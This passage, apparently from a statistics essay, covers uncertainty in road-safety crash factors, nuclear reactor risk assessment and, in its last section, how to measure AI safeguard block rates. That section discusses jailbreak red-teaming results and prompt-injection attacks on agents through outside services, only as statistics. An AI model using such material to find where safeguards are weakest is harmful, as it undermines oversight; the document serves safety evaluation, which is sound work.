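- all crashes with injuries: 0.80 (0.68 to 0.95)

The review includes the federal study, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Only five of the review's 38 studies had a low risk of bias. For US studies alone, the factor for right-angle crashes was 0.87, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.04, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

The review draws on more data than the federal study, but its interval for right-angle crashes is wider because the studies it combines disagree. By the review's measure, about 94% of the variation among their estimates reflects real differences rather than chance.

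The change in right-angle crashes also varied across the seven jurisdictions in the federal study, from a 40% reduction to a 0.8% increase. If the true factors vary lognormally between jurisdictions, a standard calculation from the seven results gives a 95% range of about 0.49 to 1.16 for the factor in an eighth jurisdiction. The interval for the average, 0.70 to 0.81, is much narrower, but a city considering its first cameras needs the wider range.

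### Regression to the mean

Suppose a city has 100 junctions, each with a long-run average of five crashes a year. In any one year, about seven of them will have nine or more crashes by chance, and those seven will average 9.8 crashes each. If the city puts cameras at these junctions and the cameras do nothing, crashes there will still fall to about five each the next year. A simple before-and-after comparison would give an estimated reduction of 49%, even though the cameras had no effect.

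Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any choice based on noisy results, including picking the top-ranked options from a list. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias, so if the city did this every year and pooled the results, the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

Regression to the mean appears to have biased earlier research on cameras. The Federal Highway Administration found smaller benefits than many previous studies did and suggested this bias as a reason. Cohn and colleagues found that studies accounting for it tended to report smaller reductions in right-angle crashes with injuries.

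### Hauer's empirical Bayes correction

The federal researchers corrected for this bias with a method described by Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher. They first studied similar junctions without cameras and fitted an equation that predicts the number of crashes from the amount of traffic. They then combined this prediction, μ, with the number of crashes recorded at the camera site before installation, x:

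corrected number = w × μ + (1 − w) × x, where w = k / (k + μ)

The researchers estimate k from the similar junctions. When junctions with the same traffic have much the same crash rate, k is large and the prediction gets more weight.

The federal report illustrates the method with an invented junction. It had 22 right-angle crashes with injuries in under five years, but the equation predicts only 3.455 for a junction with its traffic. With k at 1.44, the prediction gets a weight of 1.44/(1.44 + 3.455), or 0.29. The corrected number is 0.29 × 3.455 + 0.71 × 22, or about 16.5, and the other 5.5 crashes are attributed to chance.

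The period after installation was 15 months, for which the equation predicts 0.916 crashes. Scaling 16.5 by 0.916/3.455 gives 4.38 crashes expected without a camera, and four occurred. Scaling the original 22 instead would have given 5.83 expected crashes and an estimated reduction of 31%. With the corrected figure of 4.38, the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 0.91. Hauer's formula lowers this to 0.875 because the expected number is uncertain, so the final estimate is a 12.5% reduction.

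The standard deviation of that factor is 0.453, so one junction provides almost no information about whether cameras work. In the same example, pooling five junctions reduces the standard deviation to 0.140.

The correction is a form of Bayesian updating. It assumes that crash rates at similar junctions follow a gamma distribution, which is conjugate for counts as the beta is for shares. The corrected number can be written as μ × (k + x)/(k + μ), so k acts like a number of imaginary crashes added to the record. The method is called empirical Bayes because its prior comes from data on other junctions, whereas Pfizer's statisticians chose theirs by convention.

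The accuracy of the prior therefore depends on the choice of similar junctions. If a site is dangerous for a reason the equation leaves out, such as a poor view of the side street, the correction will attribute part of a real hazard to chance. The site's own record limits this error because it has 71% of the weight in the example.

Cameras make it harder to find suitable comparison sites, because drivers may become more careful at every traffic light in the city. At junctions with lights but no cameras, right-angle crashes fell by 8.5% (standard error 2.2) after the programmes began. If the cameras caused this, comparing camera sites with these junctions would understate the benefit. The researchers therefore took time trends from junctions without traffic lights. They were not certain that the cameras had caused the 8.5% fall, partly because rear-end crashes did not show a matching increase.

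### How the Clearinghouse awards its stars

An interval doesn't show whether a study dealt with regression to the mean, so engineers need a separate assessment of quality, much as doctors use GRADE. The CMF Clearinghouse rates factors from one to five stars. Its old system, described in its *Change Ahead*, awarded up to 14 points, with up to four each for study design and sample size and up to two each for standard error, potential bias and the variety of the data.

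In 2021, it planned to move to a system with a maximum of 150 points. For before-and-after studies, the points are divided as follows:

- up to 55 for the data, mainly the numbers of sites and crashes
- up to 75 for the design and statistical methods, including how the study handled bias and time trends
- up to 20 for statistical significance

A factor needs 135 points for five stars, 110 for four, 75 for three and 35 for two.

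The standard error now affects the rating only through statistical significance, which is an odd measure of quality because it also depends on how far the factor is from 1. A large, careful study showing that an intervention has almost no effect could receive fewer than the full 20 points, however narrow its interval.

When the Clearinghouse applied the new criteria to its existing factors, only about 52% kept the same number of stars, and 114 would fall from four or five stars to one or two. Missing information on the numbers of crashes and sites was among the most common reasons for changes, so a low rating may reflect an incomplete report rather than a bad study.

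The *Highway Safety Manual* relies much more on the standard error. According to CMF Clearinghouse guidance, it prints the most reliable factors, with standard errors of 0.1 or less, in bold and less reliable ones, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, in italics. Because this rule uses the plain scale, it treats very different levels of relative uncertainty alike. A standard error of 0.1 is 10% of a factor of 1 but 50% of a factor of 0.2.

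iTRANS's *Highway Safety Manual, First Edition* (2007), which describes how its compilers selected evidence for the manual, states that a small standard error indicates that a factor is accurate. Strictly, it indicates only that the factor is precise. In the city with 100 junctions, many years of data would give a very small standard error around a reduction that never happened.

One remedy is to enlarge the standard error when a study is weak. An Arizona study in the CMF Clearinghouse estimated a factor of 0.67 for right-angle crashes, with a standard error of 0.04. The adjusted standard error is 0.08, which widens the 95% interval from 0.60–0.75 to 0.53–0.85. Calculations that use the wider interval reflect some of the doubt about the study's quality. But the estimate is still 0.67, so the adjustment cannot correct a bias whose direction is known.

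### Narrow intervals with poor ratings

In one set of scores in the CMF Clearinghouse's *Before-After Rating Fields*, a precise result gets a poor rating. The study recorded 433 crashes before the measure and 144 after. If both periods had the same length and traffic, the factor would be 0.33, with a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.40. The result received all 20 points for significance.

The study earned only 50 points, enough for two stars. The raters found no sign that it had addressed regression to the mean, so they gave it no points for that, and they gave it none for time trends or a suitable comparison group. If the engineers had chosen the sites after a run of bad years, some of the fall from 433 to 144 would have happened anyway, and the interval does not measure how much.

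Ratings for red-light cameras also differ from what the standard errors alone would suggest:

| Entry in the Clearinghouse | Factor | Standard error | Points | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US jurisdictions, right-angle crashes | 0.75 | 0.03 | 140 | 5 |
| Arizona, right-angle crashes | 0.67 | 0.04 | 80 | 3 |
| Large US cities, fatal crashes | 0.76 | Not given | 105 | 3 |
| 2013 meta-analysis, head-on and left-turn injury crashes | 0.92 | 0.27 | 95 | 3 |
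| 2009 meta-analysis, right-angle crashes | 0.10 | 0.13 | 85 | 3 |
| Texas, rear-end crashes | 0.86 | 0.48 | 10 | 1 |

The unadjusted standard errors for the first two entries are almost equal, but their ratings are two stars apart. The 2013 meta-analysis has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.6, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. It still has more stars than the study with 433 and 144 crashes. Its rating means that its methods were reasonably sound, but an engineer would learn little from the meta-analysis about the size of the effect.

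The 2009 entry looks like a mistake. A factor of 0.10 means that cameras prevent 90% of right-angle crashes, far more than in the other studies. Someone may have entered a 10% reduction as 0.10 instead of 0.90. The entry's three stars don't rule out such an error, because they are a rating of the study's methods and data. The CMF Clearinghouse's *Identifying Appropriate CMFs* says that some state transport departments set a minimum number of stars for the factors they use. This entry would meet a minimum of three.

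### Multiplying the factors of several measures

Engineers often install several measures at the same junction. They usually estimate the joint effect by multiplying the measures' individual factors, which assumes that each measure removes the same share of crashes whether or not the others are present. This may not hold for red-light cameras and longer yellow lights, because both discourage red-light running. Cohn and colleagues cite research that linked longer yellow lights to a 36% fall in violations.

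Suppose a junction would have 100 crashes over several years, 40 of them caused by red-light running, and either measure alone would halve those 40. Each measure then has a factor of 0.80 for all crashes. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.64, which implies that the measures together would prevent 36 crashes. But neither measure affects the other 60 crashes. If each halves the red-light crashes independently, 10 of the 40 remain, so the measures prevent 30 crashes. If both deter exactly the same drivers, 20 remain, so they prevent 20.

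The product can also understate the benefit. A longer yellow light might give drivers time to stop gently and so prevent some of the rear-end crashes that cameras cause. We cannot tell from studies of single measures which of these effects is larger. Cohn and colleagues sensibly left out studies of red-light cameras combined with speed cameras or extra policing in order to isolate the effect of red-light cameras, but their pooled factors therefore provide no evidence on combinations.

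The interval for the product also doesn't account for this overlap. If each factor of 0.80 has an error factor of 1.1 and the errors are independent, the product has a 90% interval from 0.56 to 0.73. If both measures deter the same drivers, however, the combined factor is 0.80, which is outside that interval. Applying the factors only to the 40 red-light crashes would raise the estimate from 64 remaining crashes to 70, but the engineer would still have to judge how far the two measures overlap.

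## Reactor safety: from judged error bands to failure data

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers wanted to know how often a reactor's core would overheat and melt. They had no events to count, as road engineers do with crashes, because no core had melted in a commercial reactor of the standard US type. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had about 300 reactor-years of operation behind them, according to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). With no core melts in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% per reactor-year. This evidence alone could not rule out an average of about one core melt a year in a country with 100 reactors.

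The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, tried to do better by calculating the probability of an accident from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the three-year, $3 million project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in January 1975, published the final report that October. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, explains that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

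### Two pumps in a fault tree

The study used both fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and traces it back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers join these failures with "and" gates, where all of them must happen, and "or" gates, where one is enough. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces its possible consequences.

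Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water, and both draw through the same valve. The system fails if the valve fails or if both pumps fail. Each pump fails once in 100 demands (occasions when it has to start), and the valve fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail (the "and" gate) is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Adding the valve's 0.001 (the "or" gate) gives a probability of about 0.0011 that the system fails.

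The valve accounts for about nine tenths of this risk, so adding a third pump would hardly reduce it. Fault trees are good at exposing such weak points. In one of the two reactors the study examined in detail, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with a check valve. By 1978 this problem had been dealt with in the reactors that had it.

The study's analysts gave each component's failure probability a lognormal distribution. NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (2007) describes how they chose it. They collected failure rates from 29 sources across many industries and set the 5th and 95th percentiles to cover the spread among the sources. They rounded medians to one or three times a power of ten, and error factors to 3 or 10. The width of a distribution therefore roughly reflected how far the sources disagreed. Unlike the width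 of a beta posterior, it did not depend directly on the number of observed failures.

A computer can carry such distributions through a tree by drawing a random value for each component, calculating the probability that the system fails, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose each of two pumps has a failure probability with a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 3. If the computer draws the two values separately, the probability that both pumps fail has a median of 0.0001, a mean of 0.00016 and an error factor of 4.7. But if the pumps are the same model and the analysts have underestimated its failure rate, they have underestimated it for both. Drawing one value and using it for both pumps accounts for this shared error. The median is still 0.0001, but the mean rises to 0.00024 and the error factor to 9.

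### The Lewis review

After criticism of the study, including from members of Congress, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group thought that fault trees and event trees were sound tools. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It considered the uncertainty factor of 5 that the study had given its result too small, but did not have time to calculate a better one.

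They couldn't tell whether the study overstated or understated the risk, because it had biases both ways. It made the risk look higher by giving no credit to operators who improvise during an accident and by often using cautious values borrowed from regulation. But it may have missed some accident sequences, and it treated common-cause failures, in which several protective layers fail together for the same reason, poorly.

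The group was not much worried about the choice of the lognormal. Some of the data didn't look lognormal, and some of the fitted curves had all the data points on one side, but the group estimated that this would cause errors of no more than a factor of two or three. It also accepted expert judgement, noting that betting odds agree well with the results of horse races over the long run. It was more concerned about components for which there was no experience of failure, such as the vessel that holds the reactor core.

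The group reserved its harshest criticism for a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. A single rod fails to enter about once in 10,000 attempts, and the study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods fail together. Its analysts proceeded in three steps:

1. For a lower bound, they assumed that the rods fail independently, which gives 0.0001³, or one in a trillion.
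2. For an upper bound, they assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all of them fail, which gives one in a million.
3. They assumed a lognormal distribution with its median halfway between the bounds on the logarithmic scale, which gives one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason why the truth should lie halfway between it and the upper bound. A normal distribution between the same bounds would have given an estimate of about one in two million, 500 times higher.

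If the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about seven in a million, which is above the upper bound. An implausibly low lower bound therefore makes the risk look tiny if the analyst reports the median, and larger than anyone believed if she reports the mean.

The NRC's staff had meanwhile learned of an actual failure of the system that inserts the rods in an emergency, found during a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would remain undetected for about two weeks on average, so the chance of the system being broken when needed was about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000, which was four to five times the study's estimate. A single failure is also weak evidence, but the staff's figure is based on an observed event.

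Other gaps made the error bounds too narrow. The study examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding uncertainty for the differences between them. In one of the two, an automatic device reduced the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten, but many reactors lacked it in 1975. The analysts also left some uncertainties out of the final calculation, including those about the biological effects of radiation.

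Some errors came from the model itself. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems, and after five and a half hours the last four relief valves, which kept the reactor's pressure low, stopped working. The study's analysts calculated a 63% chance that these valves would have failed sooner, assuming that valves fail at random with an average lifetime of five and a half hours. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which frequent use had emptied. The group pointed out that by the same reasoning, a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank has a fair chance (about one in seven) of driving 500 on the next. A wider distribution for the failure rate would not have helped, because the valves did not fail at random.

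### The industry's comparison and the regulator's response

EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, had also reviewed the study. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a contractor found that the two reviews mostly agreed. One disagreement was about the direction of the error. The contractor judged that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, that the study could not have understated the risk by as much as a factor of 4, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

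The industry had an interest in finding that the risk was lower, but less of one in finding that the estimates were so uncertain. Its agreement with the Lewis group about the width of the error bands is therefore more persuasive than its lower estimate of the risk. If the error factor should have been 65 instead of 5, and the mean one twelfth of the original, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution would be only about a third of the study's original median. Wider error bars don't necessarily make a high risk more likely, because they can extend mostly downwards.

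In January 1979, the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. In 1975, the commission had announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed in a reactor accident.

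The commission still supported wider use of the method. It allowed its staff to use it to compare the importance of different accident sequences, but to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate.

This distinction makes sense because some errors cancel in a comparison. If two designs use the same pump and the estimate of its failure rate is three times too low, the ratio of their risks may still be about right. But the ratio will be wrong if only one design relies on redundant pumps and the analysts left out common-cause failures.

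Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial core melt. According to the NRC, the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but one core melt is little evidence of whether the study's absolute probabilities were right.

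### From judgement to failure records

The NRC now keeps risk models of all US commercial reactors and takes their inputs mainly from the plants' failure records. It uses beta distributions for failures on demand, such as a valve that doesn't open, and gamma distributions for failures over time, such as a pump that stops while running.

A gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), has a mean of a/b, where a acts like a number of failures and b like a length of time. After n failures in a further time T, it becomes Gamma(a + n, b + T). For example, plants recorded 35 small internal leaks in air-operated valves over 1.11 billion valve-hours of operation. The Jeffreys prior for a rate adds half a failure and no time, so the posterior is Gamma(35.5, 1.11 billion), with a mean of 3.2 leaks per 100 million hours.

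The NRC says it moved away from the lognormal because the beta and gamma distributions cover the right ranges, match the usual assumptions about how failures occur, and are easy to update with data from a single plant.

Old records can mislead because equipment has improved a great deal since the 1970s, so *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* has been updated several times. For the update covering data to 2020, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) chose the most recent 15 years as a compromise between having current data and having enough of it. Many of the records come from tests, which may differ from real emergencies. For relief valves, Ma and colleagues now count only real demands, because these better represent how the valves perform in place.

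The *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (2013), which covers data to 2011, lists this distribution for the probability that an air-operated valve fails to open or close:

- Beta(1.11, 1168), with a mean of 0.00095 and a 90% range from 0.00006 to 0.0027

It applies to valves with no more than 20 demands a year and comes from data for 1998 to 2010. The 2020 update, with data from 2006 onwards, gives:

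- Beta(0.832, 1490), with a mean of 0.00056 and a 90% range from 0.00002 to 0.0018

The mean is 41% lower. Each figure is based on roughly a hundred failures, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. Either the valves became more reliable or the analysts selected and counted the data differently. The earlier study found no significant trend in the failure probability of these valves between 1998 and 2011.

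### Why the range is so wide

The 2020 distribution comes from 83 failures in 165,942 demands. If every valve had the same failure probability, these data would give a 90% range of 0.00042 to 0.00060. The published range is far wider because it also covers differences between plants. Ma and colleagues estimate these differences by empirical Bayes, the approach Hauer used for road junctions. A forecast for a single plant needs the wider range, as did the forecast for red-light cameras in a new city.

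The method sometimes produces odd results. In the same update, two failure probabilities for air-operated valves come from the same 165,942 demands but have very different levels of uncertainty. The probability that a valve fails to open has a 90% range of 0.00024 to 0.00038, a factor of 1.6. The probability that it fails to close has a 90% range of 0.000002 to 0.00066, a factor of nearly 300.

The reason is that the analysts used empirical Bayes for closing but not for opening. They fall back on a Jeffreys prior and the pooled industry data when the empirical Bayes calculation gives no result, or when it gives a distribution so wide that its 5th percentile is more than four orders of magnitude below its mean. Pooling is reasonable if the plants hardly differ, but if they seem to differ enormously, it ignores those differences and can give a distribution that is much too narrow. When the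 distribution was too wide, the 2007 edition instead raised a to 0.3 and kept the mean, which left the distribution wide.

### Updating at one plant

Engineers can use the industry distribution as a prior for their own plant. If a plant's air-operated valves fail twice in 500 demands, a rate of 0.4%, the 2011 update's prior of Beta(1.11, 1168) becomes a posterior of Beta(3.11, 1666), with a mean of 0.19%. That is about double the industry average but less than half the plant's own rate. The prior counts as much as 1,169 demands, compared with the plant's 500, so it provides about 70% of the information.

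The table compares this with three other priors. The third has the same mean as the 2011 prior but less than half its weight.

| Prior | Weight in demands | Posterior mean | Posterior 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 update, Beta(1.11, 1168) | 1,169 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 to 0.0039 |
| 2020 update, Beta(0.832, 1490) | 1,491 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 to 0.0030 |
| Weaker, same mean as 2011, Beta(0.5, 525) | 526 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 to 0.0054 |
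| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0011 to 0.0110 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 3.5, although the plant's record is the same. As with the chatbot filters, a strong prior is better only if the earlier cases are comparable. If the plant uses an unusual valve or runs it in harsher conditions, a weaker prior gives the plant's own record more influence.

A distribution that works well as a prior may not work well in a risk model. The 2007 report used wide distributions for some components so that a plant's own data could easily change them. According to Ma and colleagues, these made the final estimates of core damage too uncertain, so later editions replaced them with distributions based on the Jeffreys prior. The NRC mainly needs the distributions for its own models, but if a plant uses them as priors, its own data may now change them less.

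### Checking the prior against the data

Before combining a prior with data, an analyst should check that the two are compatible, because Bayes' rule will produce a posterior even if they aren't. A standard check in this field uses the prior alone to calculate the probability of a record at least as extreme as the one observed. If that probability is very low, such as below 5%, the analyst should question the prior, the data or the assumption that this plant resembles the others.

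The probability of two or more failures in 500 demands is 10% under the 2011 prior, so the record is not surprising. Under the 2020 prior it is 5%, so the same plant could come close to failing the check.

Five failures, however, would be hard to reconcile with the 2011 prior, which gives five or more a probability of only 0.3%. Updating the prior anyway would produce a posterior mean of 0.37%, little more than a third of the observed 1%. Analysts should instead find out whether the valves share a defect or have been poorly maintained, and use a weaker prior if so.

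The 2007 report covers 171 combinations of component and failure type. A plant that checked all of them at the 5% level could get eight or nine false alarms even if it were typical in every way. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate rather than to discard the prior automatically. If engineers switched to a weak prior whenever their record looked bad but kept the industry prior whenever it looked good, their estimates would be biased.

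### Common-cause failure

Even perfect data on single pumps would not show how often two pumps fail together. If each fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake on both pumps. These shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Independent failures of both pumps add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The pumps therefore fail together about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times as often as if all their failures were independent.

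Extra pumps provide much less protection when shared causes can disable them all. If failures were independent, adding a third pump would reduce the probability that all fail from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With shared causes that disable all three, the probability falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Using different kinds of pumps, or putting them in separate rooms, would usually reduce the risk more than adding another of the same kind. Similarly, adding AI safeguards provides less protection when they share blind spots.

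The fire at Browns Ferry damaged systems that were supposed to back each other up, partly because the builders had not followed the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart. Lewis and colleagues doubted that the Reactor Safety Study had found all the ways such failures could happen. They thought the best protection was to deal directly with the causes, among them fires, earthquakes, floods and human error.

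Analysts still need to estimate the shared fraction, and they can use a beta distribution for it. Beta(1, 9), for example, has a mean of 10% and counts as much as ten observed failures. If engineers then find that the other pump failed from the same cause in 2 of 40 pump failures, the posterior is Beta(3, 47), with a mean of 6% and a 90% range from 1.7% to 12.3%. Even if we know that each pump's probability of failure is exactly 0.01 per demand, the probability that both fail has a 90% range of 0.0003 to 0.0013. For larger groups of pumps, analysts need separate fractions for failures of two, three or more at once, and can use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two categories.

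This approach would also have improved the control rod calculation. The study assumed a shared fraction of 1% for its upper bound and zero for its lower bound. An analyst who treated every fraction in that range as equally likely would have got a mean of about one in two million, compared with the published one in a billion. Most of the difference comes from where the analyst places the uncertainty. Only a tiny part of the range of shared fractions gives results as low as the published figure.

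Shared failures are rarer than single ones, so the prior often has a large effect on the estimate. If none of 20 recorded failures was shared, the Jeffreys prior still gives a mean shared fraction of 2.4%. For two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands, that fraction makes a joint failure more than three times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently. To be 95% sure that the fraction is below 1%, the engineers would need about 300 failures with none shared, which would take about 30,000 demands. Even a fraction of 1% would double the probability that both pumps fail, compared with independence.

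## Testing an AI safeguard when few failures are seen

Testers can attack an AI system thousands of times before anyone relies on it, whereas engineers can't melt reactor cores to measure how often reactor safeguards fail. Thousands of tests should give a narrow interval around the AI safeguard's failure rate, but that interval is trustworthy only if the tests are independent, the scoring is correct and real attackers resemble the testers. All three conditions are doubtful for AI safeguards.

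### How testers measure a block rate

Testers start with a set of harmful requests that the system should refuse. An attacker, either a person or a program, rewrites each request to get it past the safeguard. A judge, usually another language model, marks each reply as harmful or not. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the expected share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds. The block rate is 1 minus this share.

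A filter's block rate means little without the share of harmless requests it also refuses, because a filter that refuses everything has a block rate of 100%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can widen the safety margin of its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content, to catch more harmful requests, but this also blocks more harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a safeguard that refused 0.05% of production traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

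We can turn this into an interval by counting hours instead of attempts. With no successes in 1,700 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/1,700, or about one success per 570 hours. The Jeffreys prior for rates, which the NRC uses for valves, gives one per 890 hours. Both bounds assume that every hour of testing has the same chance of success. But testers learn as they go, so one skilled person's 500th hour may be more dangerous than the first hour of 500 different people. The count of zero also depends on the definition of success, because an attack that got seven detailed answers would not count.

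### Intervals when almost everything is blocked

For separate attempts, the textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which works well for large samples. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They checked how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

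The textbook intervals achieved only 92.5% coverage with 100 questions. An exact calculation for the same design gives an average coverage of about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with three. With three questions, half of the simulated tests end with every answer right or every answer wrong, which produces an interval of zero width that misses the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where some intervals shrank to zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, doesn't help if all 100 attacks in a test were blocked, because every resample will also show 100 blocked attacks.

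Wilson's interval avoids the collapse. If p is the observed failure rate in n attempts and z is 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With no failures in 100 attempts, the terms in z² remain and the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. After k failures in n attempts, its lower end is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), or zero if k is zero. Its upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). An analyst with a uniform prior takes both percentiles from Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which gives a slightly narrower interval.

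| Method (95% intervals for the failure rate) | 0 failures in 100 | 1 failure in 100 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 92% |
| Uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.24% to 5.4% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 98% |

The last column is the most relevant for a good safeguard. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 attempts have no failures, and the textbook interval misses the true rate in all of them. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals miss it when a test has three or more failures.

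Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. However, their main simulation gives the uniform prior an advantage because it draws the true rates from that same uniform distribution, which guarantees the right coverage on average. They also tried other distributions, and the method generally did no worse than the textbook formula. But average coverage is less reassuring for a developer who wants to claim that a safeguard almost never fails, because that claim concerns failure rates close to zero. Clopper-Pearson's extra width seems acceptable in that case.

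### Related prompts are not independent trials

Attacks that reword the same original are worth fewer independent tests than their number suggests, and a beta distribution can show how many fewer. Suppose each original has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with d pseudo-observations. Results for two rewordings of the same original then have a correlation of 1/(d + 1), and n attacks in groups of m are worth only

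n / (1 + (m − 1)/(d + 1))

independent ones. If the 50 attacks on the chatbot filter were ten rewordings each of five originals, they would be worth 35 independent attacks with d at 20, nine with d at 1, and close to five with d near zero.

The loss can be much larger in real data. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analyses 15,960 attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The attacks come from 266 pairs of tasks, with 60 runs per pair. Agents acted unsafely in 9,199 runs. In 7,810 of these (84.9%), the attack arrived through a response from an outside service instead of a local file.

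If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for this share would be 84.2% to 85.6%. The published interval, which comes from resampling whole tasks, is 80.1% to 89.4%, more than six times as wide. The 9,199 runs therefore give only as much information about the share as about 230 independent runs would. All 60 runs of a pair use the same route, so repeat runs add almost no information about how common each route is. Even the wider interval doesn't account for similarities between tasks set in the same scenario.

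The share is also weak evidence of which route is more dangerous, because the benchmark's designers used outside services in 84.6% of the pairs. Agents acted unsafely in 58% of runs with outside services and 56% of runs with the other route.

### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

Resampling whole groups works poorly when there are few groups. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, proposes hierarchical models instead. These models nest repeated attempts within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains. Each group has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that it shares with similar groups, and the model estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the data at once.

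The estimate for a group with few results is pulled towards the shared mean, much as Hauer's method pulls a junction's crash record towards the prediction for similar junctions. Suppose a filter's block rates in different languages follow Beta(18.8, 1.2), with a mean of 94%. If it blocks three of five attacks in one language, the estimate for that language is 87%. If it blocks 30 of 50, the estimate is 70%. Both observed rates are 60%, but the larger sample moves the estimate further from 94%. HiBayES applies the same idea on the log-odds scale and estimates the strength of the pull from the data.

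This makes estimates more stable, but it can make a poorly tested language look safer than its own results suggest. A safety team that sees three of five attacks blocked should run more tests in that language before relying on the 87%.

Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. The average over all the questions is 78%, because far more of them are reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts the overall rate midway between the two domains' rates, with an interval wide enough to include both. Which average is better depends on what people will use the model for. Attackers choose which requests to send to a safeguard and will prefer the domain where it is weakest, so the separate rates matter more than either average.

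Another example used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with about ten attempts per task for each model. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. GAIA tests capability, but if a safeguard's results look similar, a tenth attempt with the same request adds little information.

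*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also separates the noise between runs of the same task from the differences between tasks. Extra runs of the same task reduce only the noise, so a tester with a fixed budget will often learn more from new tasks.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways to calculate intervals. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they weren't. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but the estimates shifted a lot with the amount of data. Hierarchical models were the most stable on the agent benchmark. The paper's statistical models are part of the HiBayES software, so this may not be an independent test of the approach.

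### When the judge makes mistakes

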